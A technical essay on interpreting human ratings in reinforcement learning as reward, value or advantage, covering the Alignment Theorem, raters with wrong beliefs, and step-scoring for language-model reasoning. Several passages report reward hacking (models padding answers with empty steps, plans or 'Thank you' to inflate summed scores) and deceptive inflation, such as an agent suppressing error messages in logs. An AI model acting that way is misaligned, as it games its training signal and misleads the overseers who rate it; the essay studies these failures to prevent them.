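A learner may have some idea of which reading is right, for instance from a pilot study. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the ratings being rewards. The expected loss is $1-p$ for walking and $8p$ for sitting, so the learner should walk whenever $p$ is above 1/9, even if it thinks the ratings probably aren't rewards. At even odds, walking loses 0.5 on average and sitting loses 4.

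For larger tasks, the learner can do the same calculation more conveniently by averaging the reward functions that the readings imply, weighted by their probabilities, and planning with the result. This works because expected return is linear in the rewards. If the readings are equally likely, the averages are −5.5 for walking, 0 for sitting, 10 for going and −4.5 for staying. Walking and going earns $-5.5 + 9 = 3.5$, and the agent walks.

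The prior also determines how much a pilot would help. A pilot that settled which interpretation is correct would reduce the expected loss by the smaller of $1-p$ and $8p$. This reduction is 0.5 at even odds and peaks at 8/9, when $p$ is 1/9.

The ratings can shift the odds only through the learner's beliefs about rewards. If the learner starts at even odds and considers the first reward function, which gives 0 for standing at a door, four times as plausible as the second, which gives −9, then $p$ becomes 0.8. The factor of four is a judgement about what people want, and a general preference for simplicity can't replace it. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who studied learners that infer a person's goals and her way of expressing them from the same data. If such a learner prefers the simplest combination of the two, some of its possible solutions are always degenerate.

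### Rating clips by their bootstrapped return

In the corridor example, one more rating would have shown which interpretation was right. Suppose the rater also scores the clip in which the agent walks and then goes through the door, and some clips in which it stands still. Assume that if she reports reward for single steps, she reports the total reward for longer clips, and that if she reports optimal action value, she adds the value of the final state to that total.

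| Clip | Rater who reports reward | Rater who reports optimal action value |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | −1 | −1 |
| Sit | 0 | 0 |
| Go | 10 | 10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Walk, go | 8 | −1 |
| Sit, sit | 0 | 0 |
| Stay, stay | 0 | −9 |

The first four rows agree, as they must. The clip that ends the task gives the total for walking directly, and the two raters differ on it by 9.

A learner can exploit this without knowing which rater it has. It models every rating as a bootstrapped return, the rewards in the clip plus an estimated value $V$ of the state where the clip ends, and fits the rewards and the values together. For staying at the door, the second rater's numbers give two equations:

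$$r + 0.9V = 0, \qquad 1.9r + 0.81V = -9$$

The solution is $r = -9$ and $V = 10$. The first rater's numbers give $r = 0$ and $V = 0$. A rater who adds up optimal advantages also fits the model, with advantages as the rewards and every value equal to 0. Planning with the fitted rewards is then right in all three cases.

With single steps the method fails. Add any function $\Phi$ to the values and subtract $\gamma\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s')$ from the reward of each action. Every one-step score stays the same, so the ratings can't rule the change out, although it may reverse which policy is best. In a deterministic task, a two-step clip through $s_1$ to $s_2$ exposes it. The score changes by

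$$-\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) = -\gamma\Phi(s_1)$$

which is zero only if $\Phi(s_1)$ is. Asking for a rating of the bare state, a clip in which nothing happens yet, would work too, because its bootstrapped return is just $V(s)$. But a rater who reports reward would have to write 0 there, and people may not find that natural.

Marklund and Van Roy proposed this model for comparisons and suggested that it could also describe ratings. *SP3O* (2026), a method for learning from comparisons of clips, similarly uses a preference model that falls between partial return and regret, so the value of the last state and action can affect the preference.

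### The axioms and the Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy justify the model with two axioms about a person's preferences between clips and between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over endless futures.

The first axiom requires that some reward function expresses her preferences between lotteries. She likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first's expected discounted return minus the second's has a limit of at least zero as the discount approaches 1. She therefore prefers the lottery with the better long-run average reward, and earlier gains matter only when the averages tie.

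The second axiom requires a policy and a set of dynamics, which we can think of as how she imagines events continuing after a clip. She must prefer one clip to another exactly if she prefers the future she imagines following the first to the one she imagines following the second. Her imagined continuation may be wrong, but it must have the same long-run frequencies of states wherever it starts.

The *Alignment Theorem* then has two parts:

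1. Some pair of a reward function $r$ and a value function $V$ orders all clips by bootstrapped return exactly as she does.
2. For every such pair, $r$ expresses her preferences between lotteries.

The second part is the useful one, because it holds however mistaken her imagined future is. To see why, write $\bar r$ for the average reward in that future. One pair that fits consists of the rewards minus $\bar r$ and the values computed from those reduced rewards. Her beliefs affect $V$ everywhere, but they affect the rewards only through the constant $\bar r$, which cancels when we compare two endless futures. (In a task that can end, the learner still needs to know that nothing happens afterwards, for the reasons that made constants dangerous before.)

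A rater who reports partial return seems to break the second axiom because she ignores the future. Marklund and Van Roy handle this case by adding a fictitious state without rewards and supposing that she imagines the agent moving there as soon as the clip stops. All her values are then 0, and the theorem applies.

They then pair learners that assume each of the three scores (reward, value or advantage) with raters who use each one. "Yes" means that, with unlimited data of the right sort, the learner recovers a reward function that matches the rater's goals.

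| The rater judges by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, right beliefs about the dynamics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The last column is at least as good as the others in every row. Its "yes" in the first row follows from setting the values to zero, and its "yes" in the second row follows from the theorem that advantages can serve as rewards. The "no" in the first row comes from the two-state example in which a greedy learner leaves the good state. The same example explains the middle entry of the last row, because a rater whose value estimates are all zero is judging by partial return. The other "no" in that row is there because a partial-return learner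 credits an action with the value of the states where the clips happened to end.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a related score, the *change in expected return*, which also subtracts the value of the state where the clip begins. It measures how much the situation improved. By our calculation, the bootstrapped learner is also safe with a rater who gives this score. Her score for a single step is $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which is the reward plus a potential-based shaping term. The shaping does not change which policies are optimal, even if her $V$ is wrong, provided that she gives the end of the task a value of 0 and the learner lets the reward depend on where the step led.

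### What the extra data cost

Marklund and Van Roy tried the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, so that cell had a reward of 1 and every other cell had 0. One believed the walls were solid, while the other believed the robot could leave on one side and reappear on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on all four corners. Each compared randomly generated clips of length 3, with logistic noise.

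The learner recovered the same reward function from both simulated people. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per cell, to reduce the root-mean-square error to 0.1 after rescaling the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1. That precision is modest, since guessing 0 for every cell would give an error of 0.2. The simulated people followed the model exactly, so the experiment tests whether the mathematics works with finite data but does not test whether real people judge this way.

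Marklund and Van Roy made this version deliberately hard by removing all pairs of clips that ended in the same cell. Learning slowed further when they multiplied one person's values by 2, 4 or 8, because differences in value then outweighed differences in reward. Learning sped up when every clip ended in the same cell, most of all with the enlarged values, because the value of the final state is then the same for both clips and cancels out.

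Clips that share an end state are therefore more useful to the learner than other clips. If they also share their first state, and nothing depends on chance, all three scores differ only by constants, so the learner doesn't need to know which one the rater uses. The corridor clips *sit, walk* and *walk, stay* are such a pair, which is also why they couldn't reveal which score a rater uses. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares full trajectories with the same beginning and end for this reason, so that a wrong model of the person can't distort its results.

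Combining different forms of feedback is another way to get richer data. *MAVRL* (2026) presents a method for learning one reward function from several feedback types. In its tests, when one type was misspecified, the others compensated in most cases. The combination also held up better than single types when the dynamics changed. This is a reason to collect demonstrations or comparisons alongside ratings, although simulated faults are likely to be more independent of each other than the habits of one human rater.

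### Raters with wrong beliefs about the environment

The row that defeats all three learners is the one where a rater adds up advantages and is wrong about the dynamics. Take the earlier rater who wrongly thinks that the corridor is blocked, and who therefore values the corridor at 0 and the door at 10. Here is what she writes if the clip shows her where each step led:

| Step | Advantage | Bootstrapped return | Change in expected return |
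|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the door | −1 | 8 | 8 |
| Sit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Stay | −1 | 9 | −1 |

An advantage rater judges the decision. She thinks walking leads nowhere, so she rates it low even though the agent in the clip has just reached the door. Every learner in Marklund and Van Roy's table then stays in the corridor and loses 8.

The other two scores use the outcome that she can see. If the learner also knows her values of 0 and 10, from longer clips or from ratings of the states, it can use her bootstrapped return to recover a reward of $8 - 0.9 \times 10 = -1$ for walking. This reward is correct, although her value for the corridor should have been 8. The advice to reward good decisions instead of lucky outcomes therefore has a drawback, because it makes the ratings depend on what the rater thinks an action does.

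The example assumes that she still believes in the obstruction after watching the agent walk past it. Marklund and Van Roy also keep beliefs fixed, and suggest, as an extension, letting clips change the rater's beliefs about the dynamics.

The alternative is to infer the person's beliefs. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) model a rating as reflecting how far the robot's behaviour departs from what the person thinks is optimal, and they estimate her reward function and her beliefs about the robot together. They tested the method in a simulation and in a user study where the robot's appearance misled people about what it could do. They report that it recovered the true preferences, while methods that assumed correct beliefs could get them completely wrong. The earlier ambiguity remains, though, because a rating of −1 for walking fits either a small penalty and a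 belief that the corridor is blocked, or a large penalty and a belief that it is open. A method that infers both the reward and the beliefs must rely on its prior or on behaviour for which the two explanations predict different ratings.

For demonstrations, *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) had already shown in simulation that an algorithm could estimate a person's mistaken beliefs about an environment's dynamics and then infer accurate rewards from their misguided behaviour. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) report that people's feedback can reflect their beliefs about the dynamics as well as what they want, and that standard methods can mistake a misconception for a preference.

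The effect of a slightly wrong model of the person is clearer for demonstrations than for ratings. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a small error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. They also prove that the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model if the probabilities of the person's actions respond smoothly enough to the reward.

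A rater who understands the environment can also be wrong about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people judge by advantage under an imagined policy, the one they expect the agent to follow. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one.

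The corridor example has the same structure. A rater who expects the agent to dither at the door forever will rate walking below sitting, and if the agent would in fact have gone through, it loses 8 by following her rating. If she expects it to go through and it dithers, it loses 1 by walking. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best policy the training can produce from the given clips. With unlimited noiseless judgements and an agent that can represent any policy, the ideal belief is that the agent will act optimally. With less data or a weaker agent, that assumption is often wrong. Their simulations generally gave the best results when raters' beliefs were close to the ideal. They also prove a bound on the loss in terms of the gap between the rater's belief and the ideal one.

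In one human study, what people were told about the agent's capabilities significantly changed their preferences, so briefing raters can help or hurt. A learner that fits rewards and values separately depends less on the briefing, because the Alignment Theorem holds for any policy the raters imagine.

### Raters who see only part of what happens

The bootstrapped learner's safety depends on raters seeing the outcome, and they often don't. For example, an agent may do much of its work in files that nobody opens. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses this case for raters who make comparisons. The rater forms beliefs about what happened from what she observes, then judges by the return she expects given those beliefs, $G_{\text{obs}}$, rather than the true return, $G$. A learner that ignores the difference maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is how good the behaviour looks to her.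 The same happens if she writes down $G_{\text{obs}}$ as a rating instead of making comparisons.

Such a learner can go wrong in two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent makes the person overestimate it more than she would the best policy, and looks better as a result. In *overjustification*, the agent lowers its true return to make her underestimate it less. Theorem 4.5 states that when observations don't involve chance, a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of these, unless the truly best policy looks equally good.

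For any policy, apparent return minus true return equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best than for the truly best policy, because the policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

In the examples, an agent installs software and a person reads the log. If she trusts a log that shows no errors, the agent learns to suppress error messages. If she is too suspicious of such a log, the agent learns to produce long reports she doesn't want.

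A learner that knows the person's beliefs can do better. It can recover the return function except for a constant and any changes that leave her expected return the same after every observation (Theorem 5.2). When only the constant is undetermined, small errors in the model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered return function. In four simulated cases, the learner that ignored the person's partial view never found the best policy, while the one that accounted for it found it in three. *When Your AIs Deceive You* attributes one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was also consistent with other goals.

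Nobody has beliefs about every state of a complicated system, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. In one simulation, evaluators watching a video thought that a hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew about this mistake could attribute their praise to grasping. The paper's main analysis assumes that a person can state the number her beliefs imply, so it applies to ratings without changes.

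Suppose a robot can clean the floor and the space under the bed, but the rater sees only the floor. For each area, she multiplies what cleaning it is worth to her by how likely she thinks it is that the robot cleaned it. Her rating is the sum of the two results.

- If she always puts the chance for the bed at one half, and rates a clean floor 5 and a dirty one 2, the learner can work out that the space under the bed is worth $2/0.5 = 4$ and the floor $5 - 2 = 3$.
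- If she thinks that the robot does both or neither, she rates a clean floor 7 and a dirty one 0. The learner finds out only that the two together are worth 7.

Lang and Forré call the first case *complete*, meaning that the rater's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. It is also fragile, because if she adds 2 to every rating out of politeness, the learner concludes that the space under the bed is worth 8.

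They show that an approximate description of her beliefs can replace the exact one if it is complete and *covers* the exact one, meaning that it can represent every pairing of a return function with a set of ratings that the exact one allows. They propose building such descriptions from the internal features of large AI models, but the paper is theoretical.

### Choosing what to ask for and which learner to use

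These results suggest an order in which to make the decisions.

1. Work out what the raters can see and what they believe. List outcomes that look the same to them but differ in worth, and show them more of the process where this is possible. Ask a few questions about what actions lead to and how capable they think the agent is. Correcting a belief is easier than modelling it.

2. If the ratings already exist and cover only single actions, compute the best policy under each plausible interpretation. If the policies agree, use that policy. If they differ, find the states where they part and collect ratings of a few longer clips that start there. In the corridor, one rating of *walk, go* was enough.

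3. If no more ratings are available, put probabilities on the interpretations, average the reward functions that they imply and plan with the average. Check the loss under each reading as well, because an unlikely one may carry most of the risk.

4. When collecting new ratings for one fixed environment that the raters know well, ask how each action compares with the best one available, and fix 0 as "nothing would have been better". Raters must see the alternatives. The learner can then take the highest-rated action without planning, and a planning learner provides a check, since it should arrive at the same policy.

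5. If the environment may change, or if the raters know what they want but not how to get it, ask for ratings of clips instead. Show where each clip ends, vary the lengths, and include many clips that share an end state. Include a clip in which the task is over, rated 0. Fit rewards and values together and give only the rewards to the planner.

6. If the raters judge the agent live while it learns, record its policy at every rating. Use the ratings for small updates to that policy, as COACH does, and don't pool them with old ones unless the mixture is the same for every action.

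7. Before relying on the result, have people score complete episodes from the learned policy and from a few rivals, without telling them which is which. In a deterministic task with one starting state, all three interpretations rank complete episodes the same way, so a policy that wins on the learned rewards and loses here points to a wrong interpretation or too little data. An agent that waits at the door would fail this check at once, provided that the raters watch long enough to see that it never goes through.

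## Choosing an interpretation for ratings of language-model answers and reasoning steps

When a person rates a language model's answer to a single question, it rarely matters whether she reports reward, value or advantage. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and no rewards follow it, so the action value $Q(s,a)$ equals the reward $R(s,a)$. The advantage, $R(s,a) - V(s)$, differs from the reward only by $V(s)$, which is the same for every answer to that prompt.

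Suppose a model gives two answers to a prompt equally often, one worth 6 and the other worth 8. A rater who reports reward or action value writes 6 and 8. She writes −1 and 1 if she reports advantage over the model's current policy, and −2 and 0 if she reports optimal advantage. The second answer is rated 2 points higher in each case. Training only moves probability between answers to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to every rating for a prompt has no effect. This holds even if developers also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, as they usually do.

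The constant does matter when someone compares ratings across prompts. If a team trains on every answer with a positive advantage, it will keep an answer worth 3 to a prompt where the model's answers average 2, and discard an answer worth 8 to a prompt where they average 9. The constant also matters when a team pools ratings from different stages of training, as with any ratings of a changing policy.

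### Replies in a conversation

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* applies this reasoning to ChatGPT, Llama 2 and the dialogue system Sparrow. Their developers collected comparisons between answers, fitted a score $g(s,a)$ to them, and trained the model to write answers with high scores. They described $g$ as a reward function, which is supposed to be added up over the whole task. In a conversation, each reply affects what the user writes next, but the training maximised the score of each reply on its own. This amounts to a discount of 0, a choice that the paper calls unexplained. The right discount can't be inferred from the comparisons either, because each one covers single replies and the fitted score would be the same for any discount.

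The paper's solution is to interpret $g$ as an estimate of optimal advantage. Choosing the reply with the highest score is then correct for any discount, and the developers don't need to change their code. As with TAMER, the code would also be correct if $g$ were optimal action value.

This argument shows that the training makes sense if raters judge by optimal advantage, but it doesn't show that they judge this way. The evidence for regret comes from the delivery task, where people knew what everything was worth. Someone rating one reply may have little idea how the conversation would continue.

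Suppose a user asks for a train to Newport, and there are several Newports. A guess has an average reward of 4 and ends the conversation. A clarifying question has a reward of −1 because it is a small nuisance, but it leads to an answer with a reward of 10. With a discount of 0.9, the question's value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. A model trained on ratings of single replies will ask the question if raters report optimal action value or optimal advantage, but if they report reward, it will guess and get 4 instead of 8.

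Developers might later add up the same scores over whole conversations. If the scores are action values, asking once and then answering gives a total of $8 + 0.9 \times 10 = 17$. Asking a second, pointless question before answering raises the total to 23.3, even though it lowers the true return from 8 to 6.2.

The user sees only a model's finished reply, although writing it in *tokens* (words or parts of words) can look like a long task in itself. Scoring every token except the last as 0 is a way of searching for a good reply, and it doesn't change what the score means. Developers who want a model to learn from the long-term results of its conversations need a real reward function. The paper recommends fitting one under the regret model, but says this is difficult for language models because the known method needs a new estimate of optimal advantage each time the candidate reward function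 changes.

### What a score for a reasoning step reports

The question of interpretation also arises when each step of an answer gets its own score. A *process reward model* is a program trained to score the steps of a solution, such as the lines of a mathematical argument. An *outcome reward model* scores only the complete solution.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, describe such a solution as a decision process. The state is the problem and the steps written so far, and the action is the next step. The only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, with no discounting. The value of an unfinished solution is therefore the chance that it will end in the right answer, and the advantage of a step is the change in that chance:

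$$A^\pi(s_h,a_h) = Q^\pi(s_h,a_h) - Q^\pi(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

Every step except the last has a reward of 0, so scores that vary across the earlier steps must measure something other than this reward.

Many ratings of language-model answers and reasoning steps measure correctness. Lightman and colleagues released the best-known dataset of such ratings, PRM800K, in 2023. It contains 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to maths problems. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample from MATH, a set of competition problems.

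Instructions for judging correctness often ask annotators to judge other things too. Annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) looked for the first step that was wrong or that made the right answer unreachable without revision, and every step after it also counted as incorrect. A flawless calculation that follows an early mistake is therefore labeled incorrect, so the label partly reflects the situation the solver is in. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) mixes correctness with progress. A correct step that adds little gets only the middle grade, but a logical approach that later turns out to lead the wrong way can get the top grade.

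Automatic labels usually measure the chance of eventual success. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimates it by having a second model, the completer, write eight continuations from that step. The "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, which estimates the action value under the completer's policy. The "hard" label, which the researchers used to train their scorer, is 1 if any of the eight succeeds. If each continuation has a one in four chance of succeeding, the hard label is 1 with probability $1 - 0.75^8$, or about 0.9. It therefore estimates the value of the step for a solver that gets eight tries.

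The right interpretation of a rating depends partly on how the rating will be used. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that ordinary reward models may overlook where an incomplete solution leads. This is a reason to prefer value when choosing which partial solutions to continue. In maths, the difference between reward and value may be small, because mistakes usually lead to wrong answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that scorers trained only on final answers came close to reproducing step-by-step feedback, but it says the two kinds of feedback will probably agree less in other domains.

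### Adding up the scores

In this example, the model starts with a 50% chance of solving a problem. The table shows the chance of success after each step of four solutions and several ways of combining these scores.

| Solution | Chance of success after each step | Sum | Total change | Minimum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| With a slip, then a repair | 0.6, 0.2, 1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
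| Direct, but repeating the first step twice | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Restating the problem five times, then answering wrongly | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is highest for the solution with the repeated step, and higher for the wrong answer than for the direct solution, because every step with a positive score adds to the total, whether or not it helps. This is the mistake of using value as reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes it by defining the reward for a step as the probability that the solution so far leads to a correct final answer, and the reward for the solution as the discounted sum of these probabilities.

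The differences for the direct solution are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Their sum is the last score minus the starting chance of success, so a repeated step adds nothing to the total. This is potential-based reward shaping, with the chance of success as the potential.

The minimum is also unaffected by repetition, but it is low for the solution that recovers from its error. That is wrong if the ratings measure the chance of success. If they measure correctness, the minimum makes more sense, because one false step can invalidate an argument. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) follows this distinction when testing two scorers. It uses the last score for the scorer that estimates the probability of success, and the minimum for the scorer that locates the first error.

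Another option is to multiply correctness scores, as *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) does with the probabilities that each step contains no error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct as its reward, and adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so extra steps can lower the total but can't raise it. If every step has a 90% chance of being correct, a three-step solution scores 0.73 and a ten-step solution scores 0.35, so a model might learn to leave out steps it needs.

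### Experiments on sums, clipping and minimums

*Math-Shepherd* used each solution's lowest step score to choose between finished solutions. When training a model, however, it gave a reward after each step, and the training algorithm, PPO (a widely used policy-gradient method), adds these rewards up. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

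So adding up value-like scores isn't always harmful. One possible reason is that the 512-token limit left little room for padding. The experiment doesn't test the interpretation, because the outcome and process models differed in both their training labels and how often they gave a reward.

Gao, Xu and colleagues came closer to such a test in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with a reward for correct answers, and then tried several ways of adding step scores from a process reward model. That reward model was trained on hard labels, like those in *Math-Shepherd*.

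| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers plus the sum of step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers plus clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answers plus differenced scores | 30.7% |
| Correct answers plus clipped and differenced scores | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is the result after the first of five passes through the data, because performance deteriorated badly later. The model had learned to write many empty steps, some only a single word or an emoji. In an example from Gao and colleagues, such steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20. A correct answer was worth 5 in the main experiments, so about forty steps at 0.13 each would earn more than solving the problem.

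Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.7, the direct solution in the example gets −0.1, 0 and 0. The restated problem gets −0.2 five times and then −0.7. Much like optimal advantage, the clipped score is zero for a good step and negative for a poor one.

Differencing, which Gao and colleagues call Delta, subtracts the *next* step's score from the present one, the reverse of progress. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets zero because the reward for a correct answer covers it. The direct solution therefore gets −0.2, 0.8 and 0. These rewards add up to 0.6 from the first step onwards and 0.8 from the second, so each step before the last is credited with its own score, plus the reward for a correct answer. In effect, the learner treats the score as an action value.

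All the versions with step scores used the same kind of scorer and the same algorithm, so the gap between 11.2% and about 30% is good evidence that it matters how the scores are used. It doesn't show that the value interpretation is right, because clipping worked almost as well and still sums the clipped scores. Both methods stop positive scores from accumulating, and that may be all that was needed. The best combination beat training on correct answers alone by less than one percentage point in this comparison, so the evidence that step scores help is much weaker than the evidence that summing them hurts.

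Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum of step scores with the minimum in *Stop Summation*. They trained their scorer on PRM800K, so its scores measure correctness. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. In practice they use a smooth approximation that multiplies each score by a weight, which is larger for lower scores, so the rest of the training code can still add up rewards.

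When the scores for reasoning steps were summed, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average accuracy on five sets of maths problems was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. The scorer gave high marks to steps that planned a solution, and the model learned to write plans without solving anything. With the minimum score instead of the sum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps and average accuracy reached 49.3%. Both runs used the same scorer and training problems, so the comparison isolates the rule for combining scores.

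Using the minimum only delayed the problem. At training step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. The scorer gave these high scores because its score for each step didn't depend on whether anything followed. The 49.3% figure comes from the best saved version of the model, so it doesn't include this failure.

Cheng and colleagues got their best result, 53.3%, by also rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems. Training on correct answers alone, with answers available for every problem, reached 48.3%. This comparison changes the source of the reward as well as its use, so it provides little evidence about how to interpret the ratings. Nine tenths of the five-point gap also comes from one of the five problem sets, AMC23.

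### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues argue that the reward for a step should be its advantage. They first consider a program that extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a good starting point, and another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. A program that compares action values may keep the first and drop the second, because each value also includes how good the partial solution was before the step.

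The model's own advantages add nothing new to training, because policy-gradient methods already estimate how much each step changes the model's chance of success. Adding $\alpha$ times the same advantage only multiplies the update by $1+\alpha$, without changing its direction.

Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress for a different solver, which they call the *prover* and write as $\mu$. Each step gets the credit

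$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $Q^\pi$ comes from the model's own final answers. The method depends on crediting each step with only its own progress. If the learner added up the prover's progress over the rest of the solution, the differences would cancel and leave only the outcome reward, up to a constant.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A perfect solver could recover from any step, so every step would have an action value of 1 and an advantage of 0. Setlur and colleagues show this with a prover that makes $K$ attempts and keeps a correct one if there is any. Its chance of success is $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the chance for a single attempt. Suppose that $p$ is 0.1 after one step and 0.3 after another:

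| Attempts by the prover | Chance after the first step | Chance after the second step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In their experiments on choosing among partial solutions, four attempts worked better than two or thirty-two. The table also suggests that the hard labels in *Math-Shepherd*, which measure the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, hide differences between steps from which the completer usually succeeds.

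Training the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models with progress rewards improved their test accuracy by more than 7% over training with an outcome reward model, and reached a given accuracy about six times faster. The smaller model was the better prover for both, which supports the argument that a prover need not be stronger than the model it helps. But progress rewards also add information from another solver, the prover, so these comparisons test the whole method and not just the choice of advantage over value.

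An appendix isolates that choice by replacing $A^\mu$ with $Q^\mu$. If the learner could update on every possible next step, this would make no difference, because the two differ only by a constant within each state. In practice, it updates only on the steps it samples. Suppose the prover can solve a problem 90% of the time, with or without a restatement of it. Restating the problem then has an advantage of 0 but an action value of 0.9, so each time the learner restates it, training on $Q^\mu$ makes it more likely to do so again.

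This is roughly what happened in several training runs, where the model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and failed to find better solutions. Of these experiments, this is the most direct test of advantage against action value, but the evidence is qualitative. Setlur and colleagues give four examples, at least one of which still ends with the right answer, and report no accuracy figures for the comparison.

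### Scoring the steps of agents

Step scores are harder to interpret for agents that search for information or operate a computer. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers must estimate this from eventual outcomes. This makes the scores more like estimates of value. Even where correctness has a clear meaning, it may have several parts. For models that answer questions by retrieving documents, *PRO-Step* (2026) judges both whether a step is logically valid and whether the retrieved passages support it.

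Some recent systems average step scores instead of summing them. *rePIRL* (2026) uses the average step reward to limit exploitation when training its reward model. *SeekJudge* (2026), a method for training agents that use computers, averages step scores so that an attempt doesn't score higher just for being longer. It combines the average with a score for the whole attempt, compares eight attempts at the same goal, and gives every step within an attempt the same advantage. This treats the attempt as a single action with a single rating. It then matters much less whether the rating measures reward, value or advantage, but the learner gets no information about which steps were good.

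An agent can still raise an average by adding steps that score above it. In the three-step example, adding two closing remarks that repeat the correct answer raises the average from 0.8 to 0.88. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested normalising rewards for length. Repeating a solution's last sentence enough times made it score higher than the original. Developers can check any scoring rule for this problem before training by repeating a step in a correct solution and seeing whether the solution's score rises.

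Changing how the scores are combined doesn't correct errors in the scores. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on process reward models can exploit systematic errors in them. One response is to replace the learned score with automatic checks, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* does. For example, it checks that an operation's output has the form its definition requires. Such checks are hard to exploit but cover only what a program can verify.

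Another response is to grade each token by how well it matches the choices of a stronger model, the teacher. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this form of training, called on-policy distillation, as a process reward. The grade for a token is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a|s) - \log \pi(a|s)$$

The average grade over the learner's own choices in a given state is never above zero, and is zero only when the two models agree, so extra tokens can't raise the total grade on average. If the teacher is Boltzmann-rational, the first term is its optimal advantage multiplied by $\beta$, plus a constant for each state. The grades are then close to the advantage interpretation, but the learner is also trained to copy the teacher's mistakes.
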